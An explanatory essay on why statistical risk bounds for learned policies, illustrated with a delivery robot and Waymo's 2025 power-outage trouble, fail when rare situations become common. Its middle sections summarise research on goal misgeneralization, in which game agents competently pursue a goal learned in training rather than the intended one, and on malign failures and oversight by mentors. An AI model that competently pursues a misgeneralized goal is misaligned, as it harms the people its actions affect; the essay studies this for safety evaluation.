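# How Risk Estimates for Learned Policies Depend on the Assumed Frequency of Rare Situations

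## What a risk estimate for a learned policy says

A learned policy is a rule, fitted to data, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Researchers have trained such policies to fly drones around obstacles and to grasp unfamiliar objects. Anyone who has to approve a policy for use wants to know how often it will fail. Engineers typically run the policy many times, count the failures and compute an upper limit on the failure rate. The result is an average over situations, weighted by how often each is assumed to occur, so it depends on those assumed frequencies as well as on the policy. If a situation assumed to be rare turns out to be common, the result can be badly wrong even though the policy has not changed.

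### Risk as an average

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, give a set-up general enough to cover most cases. The environment, written E, is everything outside the robot that affects how a run goes: an obstacle field, a gust of wind, the object in front of the gripper. The policy, written π, turns sensor readings into control inputs. Let the policy run in an environment for a fixed time, and the run has a loss C(π, E) somewhere between 0 and 1. Where only failure matters, the loss is 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other. Majumdar and colleagues then assume that environments come from some probability distribution D. The risk of the policy is its average loss over D:

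R_D(π) = E_{E~D}[C(π, E)]

The first E on the right stands for "expected value", and the subscript means that environments come up at random with the probabilities in D. With a loss of 0 or 1, the risk is the probability that the policy fails on a single run.

Nobody can write down D for real streets or real kitchens, and Majumdar and colleagues' method uses only a list of sample environments. But D can often be described more coarsely by sorting environments into situation classes, each a set of environments in which the policy faces the same kind of problem. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) does this for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves the safe range. Its classes are types of plant incident. The failure probability of the whole system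 is the sum, over all classes, of each class's frequency times the failure probability within that class.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A small delivery robot crosses streets on its own, and one run is one crossing. It fails if a vehicle hits it or has to brake hard for it. At ordinary crossings the robot fails once in 10,000 runs. Where the traffic signals are dead, it fails half the time. Its developer assumes that dead signals turn up in one run of 10,000. The risk is then

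0.9999 × 0.0001 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00015,

or about one failure in 6,700 crossings. A third of that comes from dead signals, although they make up a ten-thousandth of the runs. The figure 0.0001 appears in both products, and it means different things in the two places. In the first it describes the robot's behaviour at ordinary crossings. In the second it describes the city, or what the developer believes about the city, and no amount of work on the robot would change it.

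### Tests from one distribution

The developer of a real robot would not know the failure rate within each class. She would have to infer R_D(π) from test runs, each of which must be an independent draw from D. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain the idea with an urn that holds balls of two colours. Someone draws a ball and puts it back each time, so the chance of drawing a black ball is always the same and no draw affects the next. This model applies even to a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, because chance determines which input arrives next, just as it determines which crossing the robot meets next.

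Keeping trials independent takes care with physical robots. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) requires that the outcome of one run not influence the outcome of another, and that conditions not shift between runs. A team breaks these requirements if it keeps running trials until enough of them have gone well, or if it continues while the light in the room changes at sunset. The paper recommends writing a plan before the first run that fixes the number of runs and how starting conditions are chosen. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot operates continuously. Fifty crossings at one junction on one afternoon may therefore provide much less information than fifty independent crossings.

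These rules govern how to sample from D. Tests can follow them, and be fully independent, even if D does not resemble the place where the robot will work. The assumed distribution, D, is the set of probabilities an estimate relies on, whether someone stated them or they follow from how someone picked the test cases. The distribution in use, U, is the set of probabilities with which environments occur once the policy is at work. The policy's risk is R_D(π) under D and R_U(π) under U, and people who share a pavement with the robot care about R_U(π).

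### Two probabilities in one guarantee

The simplest risk estimate is the share of tests that failed. A guarantee is stronger because it gives a proven upper bound on risk under stated assumptions, usually at a stated confidence level. The bound and the confidence level are both probabilities and are easy to confuse.

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why a learning guarantee must allow for both some error and some chance of failure. In this model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learning algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule whose error is at most some small ε. In general, ε cannot be zero, because ruling out every rare corner case could require seeing every possible instance. δ cannot be zero either, because the examples are drawn at random and may be unrepresentative.

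In a test campaign, the bound on failure per run corresponds to ε and describes future runs, while the confidence level corresponds to 1 − δ and describes the sampling. Vincent and colleagues define confidence as the fraction of random outcomes in which the bound holds. If many teams each drew a fresh set of tests and applied the same method at 95% confidence, at least 95% of them would get a true bound, and the rest would have no way to tell that theirs was false.

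A 95% confidence level does not mean there is a 95% chance that a particular robot meets its target. Ladkin and Littlewood mistakenly describe 95% confidence as a chance of more than 19 in 20 that the required condition holds. Calculating that chance would require a probability, assigned before any tests, that the condition holds, and the method described here does not use one.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an acceptance test for policies that a customer buys without being able to inspect their inner workings. The customer sets the highest failure probability she will tolerate, 5% in most of the paper's experiments, and separately sets a confidence level. She accepts the policy only if the upper bound on its failure probability, at that confidence level, is at or below her limit. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% means she needs stronger evidence to accept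 the policy, but it doesn't change how dangerous the policy is.

### The bound from a clean record

The simplest guarantee covers a policy that has passed every test. Suppose the developer holds the policy fixed, tests it in N environments drawn independently from D, and sees no failure. Let q be a candidate value for the policy's risk.

If the risk R_D(π) is q, the policy passes one test with probability 1 − q. This requires the test to be drawn from D, because R_D(π) is the chance of failure only for environments drawn from D. Since the tests are independent, the policy passes all N of them with probability (1 − q)^N, which falls as q rises. With N = 3,000, a robot that fails once in 2,000 runs on average would pass every test about 22% of the time. The figure is about 5% for a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs and about 0.25% for one that fails once in 500.

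The developer now picks α, the probability of being misled that she is willing to accept, and solves

(1 − q)^N = α, which gives q = 1 − α^(1/N).

She reports this q as her upper bound. If the true risk is q or less, the bound is correct. If the true risk is higher, the probability of a clean record was below α. The method therefore gives her a wrong bound with probability at most α, which is what confidence 1 − α means. With 3,000 clean tests and α = 0.05, q is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. She would need about 4,600 clean tests for 99% confidence in the same figure, as the tables in Ladkin and Littlewood show. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, to support a claim of 1 in 1,000.

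For small q the formula reduces to q ≈ ln(1/α)/N, and since ln 20 is close to 3, the 95% bound is roughly 3/N. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the same shortcut to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no deaths or complications. Using the exact formula, *Physical AI* puts the 95% bound at 13.9% after 20 robot trials without a failure and at 5.8% after 50. Vincent and colleagues observe that robotics researchers commonly evaluate policies on fewer than 50 runs, so a policy with no failures in such an evaluation could still fail about once in every 17 runs.

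If some runs fail, the estimate requires a longer formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which follows the same logic and reduces to the expression above when none fail. GS and colleagues calculate that certifying a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

The derivation also holds only if the policy stays the same from the first test to the last. Bishop and Povyakalo note that if a nuclear protection system fails a test, its makers have to correct the software and restart the count from zero. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much harm it could do, so it is cautious to treat the repaired program as a new one. Retraining a policy deserves at least the same caution, since it can alter behaviour in situations unrelated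 to the failure that prompted it. The developer also cannot count the training environments as tests, because she has already fitted the policy to them. Majumdar and colleagues prove bounds for that case by other means.

### A claim about a pair

D disappears after the first step of the derivation, leaving a formula that contains only N and α. The result therefore looks like a property of the robot, but it bounds R_D(π), which depends on D. To use the bound as a forecast for real streets, the developer must also assume that U equals D, and no number of clean tests can establish that.

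Reliability engineers have long stated the assumption that tests follow the same distribution as demands in operation. It is the first of five assumptions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists for the clean-record bound. The other four, as reproduced by Bishop and Povyakalo, are that the tests are independent, failures are reliably detected, there are more than 100 tests, and none of them fails. If the frequencies in testing and operation differ, the standard bound does not apply as it stands, and Bishop and Povyakalo derive a corrected one.

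Ladkin and Littlewood hold that it is not enough for a customer's inputs to nearly match the historical ones. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer does its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The maker's operating history will usually leave the mode out, because nobody regards it as ordinary operation. A customer's inputs may then match the historical ones except for an occasional input that happens to be the switching combination, and her system will fail each time that input arrives.

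The delivery robot shows how much a risk estimate depends on the assumed frequency. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 crossings from D. On average, 0.3 of them will have dead signals, and there is a 74% chance that none will. The robot has a 64% chance of passing all 3,000. If it does, she can report a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Her report will be true, since R_D(π) is 0.00015, and she will have made no statistical mistake, but she will very probably never have seen the robot face a dead signal. Under D, dead signals could add at most 0.0001 to the risk, even if the robot failed at every one. They have so little effect on the estimate because she assumed that they are rare, and the tests contain almost no evidence about how the robot handles them.

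Learning theorists call Valiant's model "distribution-free" because its guarantee holds whatever D is, so nobody needs to know D to use it. But as Servedio stresses, the guarantee applies only when the rule is tested on the same distribution that supplied the examples. He compares a learner facing a different distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. The clean-record bound is distribution-free in the same restricted sense.

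Littlewood wrote in 2000 that people speak loosely of the reliability of an ordinary software product when they mean its reliability in a particular environment. An operating system that is dependable at one site can cause trouble at another. A risk estimate for a learned policy is likewise a claim about the pair (π, D). The developer's estimate of 1 in 1,000 applies to the robot only under her assumed list of crossing frequencies. She does not yet have an estimate for the same robot in a city with frequent power cuts.

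## The objection, premise by premise

Every statement in the developer's report is true, yet a city with frequent power cuts would be unwise to rely on it. The reasoning behind that judgement applies to any learned policy whose guarantee rests on sampled environments. It has four premises:

1. The guarantee bounds the policy's average loss under the assumed distribution.
2. Such an average puts hardly any limit on the loss in a situation class to which the assumed distribution gives little weight.
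3. That situation class may have more weight in use.
4. The policy's loss in that class may be large.

The risk in use may therefore be far above the bound, even though the proof of the bound is correct. The argument shows only that the guarantee does not rule out a dangerous policy, not that any particular policy is dangerous. Anyone who disputes the argument has to reject a premise or show that the same reasoning would also lead to clearly false conclusions.

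### One frequency, two risks

The simplest case has two situation classes. Let r0 be the policy's failure probability in ordinary situations, r1 its failure probability in the rare class, and p the share of runs that fall in the rare class. The risk is then

R(p) = (1 − p)·r0 + p·r1 = r0 + p·(r1 − r0).

This is a straight line in p with slope r1 − r0. If a policy fails equally often in both classes, the line is flat and its developer can ignore p. The delivery robot fails at one in 10,000 ordinary crossings and at half of all crossings with dead signals, so its slope is 0.4999.

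When dead signals turn up once in 10,000 crossings, the risk is about 0.00015, as before. When they turn up once in 100, it is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051,

or one failure in 196 crossings. That is some 34 times the earlier figure, and five times the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the developer reported at 95% confidence. The frequency rose a hundredfold and the risk rose less, because two thirds of the original risk came from ordinary crossings, which contribute about as much as they did before.

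The frequency also determines which repairs are worth making. If the developer halves the failure rate at ordinary crossings, the risk falls by a third under her assumed distribution, but by only 1% in the city where one signal in 100 is dead.

This argument assumes that r0 and r1 stay fixed as p changes. If a power cut also puts out the street lamps, the robot may do worse at dead signals than it did in any test, and the estimated risk at dead signals would then be wrong as well as p.

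### "The theorem holds for every distribution"

These guarantees are distribution-free, but as Servedio stresses, they require the examples and the later cases to share one distribution. A learning theorist who objects that no change of frequencies can invalidate them would be overlooking a change between the examples and the later cases. Problems in which the distributions differ fall outside the standard setting that von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) describe in *Statistical Learning Theory*.

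The order of the quantifiers makes the point precisely. The clean-record guarantee has this form:

for every D: Pr over tests from D [ R_D(π) ≤ q ] ≥ 1 − α.

"For every D" stands outside the probability. Someone fixes D first, then draws the tests from it, then averages the loss over it. D may be any distribution, but it is the same one in both places. The protest needs a different statement:

for every D: Pr over tests from D [ for every U, R_U(π) ≤ q ] ≥ 1 − α.

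Here "for every U" is inside the brackets. Since U may put all its weight on a single environment, the bracketed claim is true only if the policy's loss is at most q in every environment. The robot is a counterexample. It has a 64% chance of passing all 3,000 tests from D, and whenever it does, the developer reports a q of 1 in 1,000. But if U contains only dead signals, the robot's risk is 0.5.

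### How weakly an average limits its rare parts

Suppose the developer knows only that the overall risk is at most ε. The rare class contributes p·r1 to that risk, so r1 can be at most ε/p. If ε is 0.001 and p is 0.0001, this limit is 10, which tells her nothing about r1 because a probability can't exceed 1. To get r1 below 5% from the overall risk alone, she would need an ε of 0.000005, which would take about 600,000 crossings without a failure. Only about 60 of those would have dead signals, and 60 tests without a failure at dead signals alone would have supported the same limit.

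Markov's inequality gives the same conclusion without any sorting into classes. *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) applies it to statistical estimators. An expected loss of at most ε guarantees only that the loss is at most ε/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For a policy with an average loss of 0.001, this means a loss of at most 0.1 in 99% of runs. The bound does not restrict the other 1%, and dead signals, which occur in one run in 10,000, could all fall within it. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (2021) lists rare catastrophic events and distribution shift among the things for which a good average provides no guarantee.

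The gap arises in training as well as in testing. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) consider a learner whose examples come from a mixture of a "typical" and a "rare" distribution. In their example of face detection, a program can learn from typical pictures that faces are oval and have eyes, but it learns little from them about how to classify a watermelon. If rare examples make up a smaller share of the mixture than ε, a program with an average error of ε may get most of them wrong.

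They also suggest training until the program makes no mistake on any training example. A few rare examples may then be enough, because the typical ones have already eliminated most of the wrong rules. In their face-detection example, every wrong rule that the typical pictures fail to eliminate errs on at least an eighth of the rare ones. If one picture in 10,000 were rare, learning the rare class would take on the order of 80,000 examples, whereas the naive calculation for an error of 0.001 gives 10 million. Both figures leave out a factor for the variety of rules the program can choose from. In an experiment on photographs, their method made no training errors after 30 passes through the data and had a test error of 0.14%. The standard method still had a test error of 0.35% after 14,000 passes. However, they split the photographs at random, so the test error is again an average over the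 mixture. The method also needs rare examples to learn from, which the developer very probably does not have.

### Can an unpractised policy do great harm?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given a reason to think that rare situations cannot bring out the worst kind of failure. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, an online forum discussion, quotes and debates his argument. Most learned policies get their abilities from gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a policy's parameters step by step to reduce its loss on training examples. Gradient descent cannot make a part of the policy intelligent if that part does nothing, or almost nothing, on those examples. A "malign" failure, in which the system competently does something harmful, requires intelligence, so it must use parts of the policy that also run during training.

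The argument, applied to the four premises, would mean that a policy may be clumsy in situations it has seldom met but cannot be skilfully destructive there. The weak limit on r1 would then matter less, since the failures it allows would be clumsy ones. Christiano wanted to show something different: that people who inspect a network's inner workings have some hope of finding malign failures in advance.

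One answer is that incompetent behaviour can be harmful enough. A robot can walk out in front of a lorry by mistake, and a collision counts as a loss of 1 whether or not the policy was acting competently.

The other answer is that the policy's skill carries over to rare situations. The parts of the policy that steer and dodge at ordinary crossings also run when the signals are out, but there they may serve the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it as a system competently pursuing a goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in new situations, which can happen even if the designers specified the right goal.

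In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced such failures in simple video games. In one game, CoinRun, an agent earns a reward by getting past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before.

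In another of their games, changing only the relative frequency of familiar objects was enough to make a habit learned in training useless. An agent collects keys, uses them to open chests and earns a reward for each chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

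These are small arcade games, and a participant in the forum discussion remarks that the networks may just have found the wrong algorithm for a toy problem. Still, the results refute the general claim that a policy loses its abilities as soon as it enters an unfamiliar situation. If a delivery robot had learned to follow pedestrians, when its makers wanted it to cross once traffic had stopped, it could follow someone into moving traffic while still walking competently.

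Encouragingly, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. So a situation class does not need much weight in training to shape what the policy learns. But 2% is 200 times the share the developer assumed for dead signals. Varying the position also worked less readily in a maze game where the agent looks for cheese. When the cheese could appear anywhere within a region around its usual corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large.

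Another participant in the forum discussion proposes shutting the system down whenever it meets something unlike its training data. A second network would try to compress each input, and the system would make a controlled stop if too much of the input couldn't be compressed. For example, a factory robot would halt if it opened an emergency exit and saw daylight. The reply is that an unfamiliar machine on the factory floor might compress well and go undetected. A dead traffic light could also go undetected because it looks much like a working one.

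Stopping is not always harmless either. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo runs self-driving taxis in the city and programs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The company said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Bloomberg also reported that some cars froze and caused traffic jams.

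### Retraining as the frequencies change

Waymo announced that it would improve how its software handles power failures. Developers usually respond this way when a situation turns out to be more common than they thought. They collect data from use, retrain and carry on. If they do this quickly enough, the damage from a wrong estimate of p is only temporary.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* works out when this is enough. A setting is low-stakes if people care little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over a period much longer than retraining takes. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the number of decisions made before the system can learn from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. The corresponding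 bound per decision is proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the constant is ignored, this bound is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. The proof covers convex losses, which have no false minima where training can get stuck. For neural networks, Christiano relies on a heuristic argument and on experiments that seem to agree with it.

He also says the bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 5,000 crossings a day in the city where one signal in 100 is dead. It meets 50 dead signals a day and fails at 25 of them. If retraining takes a week, the fleet fails 175 times before the first improvement. The city might tolerate this if most of the failures made a driver brake hard, but it would not tolerate 175 collisions.

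In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examine how much of the reply still holds when a mistake can be irreparable. The usual aim in online learning, where a system learns while it works, is for the average shortfall per step to approach zero. They point out that a learner can meet this aim and still make arbitrarily many mistakes, each arbitrarily harmful. They therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the chance of avoiding it at every step. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per run looks excellent on average but has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without one.

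Since nobody can learn about catastrophes by causing them, their learner may ask a mentor what to do. They first show that, in general, a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. They then show that the rate of asking and the extra chance of catastrophe both fall towards zero if two conditions hold. The mentor's behaviour must be something a learner could pick up if mistakes were harmless, and an action the mentor showed to be safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same idea where actions have lasting effects on the surroundings. Its agent follows its own algorithm when its state is close to ones it has asked about, and otherwise asks. To use this approach, the robot would need a person on hand and a measure of similarity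 that distinguishes a dead signal from a working one.

### Dropping the independence assumption

Online learning guarantees often do not rely on D. The inputs may arrive in any order, and an adversary may even choose them. The objection about assumed distributions still applies in another form, because these guarantees bound a total over a sequence. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds has an average error of 1 in 1,000, but all 1,000 mistakes may fall on the rounds where mistakes do the most harm. Later rounds may also contain many more of these high-stakes situations than earlier ones.

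Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that includes every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter ones. It does not assume that the data are independent, and its total error is bounded. But a hypothesis can make the same predictions as the true one until some critical moment. Data from before that moment cannot distinguish the two, and the first mistake may be the one that matters. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) makes a related criticism of some distribution-free results, which show in retrospect that a procedure predicted almost as well as the best single model but imply nothing about unobserved cases.

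### Does the objection undermine all induction?

If a guarantee is worthless whenever the future might differ from the sample, the same objection applies to all learning from experience. David Hume raised this general problem in the eighteenth century. For example, someone who has seen 500 ravens, all black, has no logical ground for expecting the next one to be black. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) accepts something close to this conclusion for learning theory. It holds that Valiant's model is circular because it assumes independent examples from one distribution, and that the result is "mere computation" rather than genuine learning.

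The four premises do not require anything so drastic. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats Valiant's model as a partial answer to Hume, because it describes a class of situations in which induction provably works with high probability. Take a finite list of H candidate rules, one of which is correct. With

m = (1/ε)·ln(H/δ)

independent examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate that fits them all has an error of at most ε. For a million candidates, an error of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, m is about 16,800. The essay then calls the requirement that future cases come from the same distribution the theorem's most serious drawback. It compares the learner to a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems.

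A theorem of this kind is a deduction from its assumptions. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* describes statistical inferences in general as inductions "deductively guaranteed by the probabilistic assumptions of stochastic models", and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that learning theory's analysis is relative to some class of hypotheses. The reasoning would be circular only if someone offered the theorem as evidence for its own assumptions. Whether D resembles U is a separate question that people can investigate in the ordinary way. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction about ravens, whereas the doubt about the robot concerns one named situation, and the electricity company has records of how often it occurs.

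The developer can therefore answer the objection without solving Hume's problem of induction. She has to state her assumption that one crossing in 10,000 has dead signals, and calculate how much the risk would change if that assumption were wrong. By the two-class formula, each additional percentage point of dead signals adds about 0.005 to the risk, or one failure in 200 crossings. That figure depends on r1, the robot's failure rate at dead signals, and her 3,000 tests very probably included no dead signal. Until she has tested the robot at some, it is cautious to assume that it fails at all of them, which doubles the increase to one failure in 100 crossings. A city council can use that figure to calculate how common dead signals would have to become before the risk passed the level it accepts, and compare the result with its own record of power cuts.

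## Why a situation that seems rare may be frequent

The council's comparison depends on how often signals are dead, which the developer puts at one crossing in 10,000. Such a figure can be too low for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, more tests will help if she has run too few, but not if her simulator has no dead signals in it. Even when the figure is right, the failures can come as a surprise if somebody forgot to multiply it by the number of runs.

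### Too few runs

Suppose the developer estimates the frequency of dead signals by counting them in her 3,000 test crossings. If the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, the chance that she meets none is

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74,

and her estimate is then zero. There is a 22% chance that she meets exactly one, which gives an estimate of 1 in 3,000, more than three times too high. In the remaining 4% of cases she meets two or more and overestimates by more still. The average over all possible samples is exactly 1 in 10,000. But she has only one sample, and about three times in four it will give her an estimate that is too low.

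The problem is worse when there are many kinds of rare situation. Suppose a city's streets hold 1,000 kinds, such as dead signals, burst water mains and funeral processions. Each is present at one crossing in 10,000, and no two occur at once, so a tenth of all crossings involve one. A developer who samples 3,000 crossings will miss about 741 of the kinds. The robot will then meet a kind its developer has never seen in 7.4% of later crossings, or about once every 13 or 14, even though each kind is as rare as it seems.

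She can detect this from the sample if she records the kind of situation at every crossing, not only at the failures. On average, 222 kinds will occur exactly once, and dividing 222 by 3,000 again gives 7.4%, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate. If she meets no dead signals in 3,000 crossings, then by the clean-record bound their frequency could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, ten times what she assumed. She would need about 30,000 crossings for a 95% chance of meeting at least one, so the electricity company's records are a more practical source.

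In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested agents on new layouts drawn from the same distribution as the training layouts, so the limited sample was the only difficulty. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid to reach a goal and must avoid a single cell of lava. Agents trained on 1,000 layouts with a standard learning algorithm still walked into the lava on new ones. The experiment was about training, not risk estimates, but some agents performed perfectly on their training layouts, and a developer who tested them only on those layouts would have reported no catastrophes.

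### The wrong source

A larger sample does not help if its source cannot produce the situation. If the signals in a simulator are always red, amber or green, a dead signal will never appear, whether the simulator runs 3,000 crossings or three million. Testers who write scenarios by hand likewise leave out situations they don't think of. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* cites a US National Transportation Safety Board finding that a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. People cross this way on most streets every day.

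In one of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the goal was always a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. Colour and shape always occurred together in the training mazes, so running the agent in more of those mazes could not have shown which one it was following. In CoinRun, the agent collects the coin in about 95% of levels where the coin is in its usual place at the right-hand end, according to Plaut, so testing it on more of those levels would not have revealed the wrong goal either.

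Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs may not reveal the gap either. Plaut and his collaborators let a CoinRun agent hand control to a mentor when it seemed uncertain, and compared several ways of deciding when. Some of the more elaborate detectors did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually design detectors to catch. One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent still playing after a long time was likely to get it. He points out that this works only because running to the wrong end of a CoinRun level does no harm.

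A second source is a better check. The developer could randomly sample crossings from dashcam footage or a city's accident reports and count how many have no counterpart in her simulator. Accident reports over-represent dangerous crossings, so she can use them to find what is missing but not to estimate how common it is. To estimate frequency, she needs the footage or some other record of ordinary traffic.

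### A different time or place

Even a large sample from real use can fail to represent the place where a policy is later used. Plaut cites a 2018 study of neural networks that detect pneumonia in X-rays. Networks trained on one hospital's images did worse on images from other hospitals than on unseen images from the same hospital. Moving the delivery robot from a city with a reliable power supply to one with frequent power cuts would be a similar change.

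The San Francisco power failure of December 2025 shows the effect that a change in frequency over time can have. Waymo's taxis sometimes ask a remote human to confirm that it is safe to proceed at a dark signal. Waymo introduced these requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo (2026) described this larger outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though not all of these stops involved dark signals.

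The software handled a dark signal the same way at 5 pm as at noon, but many more cars were requesting help at the same time. Suppose ten remote operators can each settle one request a minute. They keep up with nine requests a minute, but at 12 a minute the backlog grows by two every minute, and after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. The two-class formula assumes that the failure rate at dark signals stays the same as they become more frequent. Here the rise in frequency made each dark signal harder to handle, so the formula would have underestimated the risk even with the right frequency.

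Power cuts also cluster in time, which makes a correct average misleading. A fleet that makes 5,000 crossings a day makes about 1.8 million a year, and at 1 in 10,000, about 183 of those have dead signals. If all 183 happen on one day, they make up 3.7% of that day's crossings. The developer's figure is right for the year but 365 times too low for the day of the outage. Sixty days of testing would have an 84% chance of missing that day, however many crossings she tested per day.

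Keeping a running count of the situation during use would reveal such a change. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about signals that are not working, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars need to ask less often. But a company can only count situations that someone has thought of. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should now ask for proof that the company can handle an earthquake. The next problem was instead flooding, which an alert that counts requests about traffic signals would not detect. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several taxis failed to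 get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

### The policy's own mistakes

A policy can also cause unfamiliar situations itself. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from what the expert observed. The recordings contain only situations that a competent expert gets into. After a small mistake, the policy may be in a situation the expert never encountered, with no example of what to do.

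Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the cost can grow with the length of the task. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, and ε the policy's chance of a mistake per decision in the situations the expert met. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, the policy would make Tε of them per run. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the expected extra cost is T²ε, and in some problems the cost does grow that fast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation. Assume the worst, that the policy never gets back on track after its first mistake and every later decision is wrong too. The first mistake falls on decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils T − t + 1 decisions, so the expected number of spoiled decisions is

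Tε + (T − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(T−1) ≤ T²ε.

Suppose the delivery robot, which learned from a human operator, makes 100 steering decisions per crossing and gets one in 1,000 wrong while on the operator's path. Tε is then 0.1, but the sum is 4.9. On a wider road that takes 200 decisions, Tε doubles to 0.2 and the sum nearly quadruples to 18.8. Situations off the operator's path never occur in the recordings, but in use they account for nearly 5% of the robot's decisions on the first road and about 9% on the second.

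Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in a racing game whose track floats in space. A cloned policy kept falling off, and more laps of expert driving did not reduce the falls, because the laps were much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. In DAgger, the remedy they proposed, the learned policy drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the policy is retrained with these examples added to the training data. After 15 rounds with about 1,000 examples each, the policy no longer fell off. They showed that a policy that makes mistakes at rate ε in the situations it reaches itself performs worse than the expert by at most uTε, where u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when an expert could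 recover within a few steps, but in the worst case it grows in proportion to T, and the bound is no better than before.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They showed that the performance gap between the learned policy and the expert need only grow in proportion to T, even if the learner never queries the expert during training. This result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that a single policy is used for all steps, and that the learner's possible policies include the expert's. If the expert acts partly at random, growth with T² is unavoidable in general.

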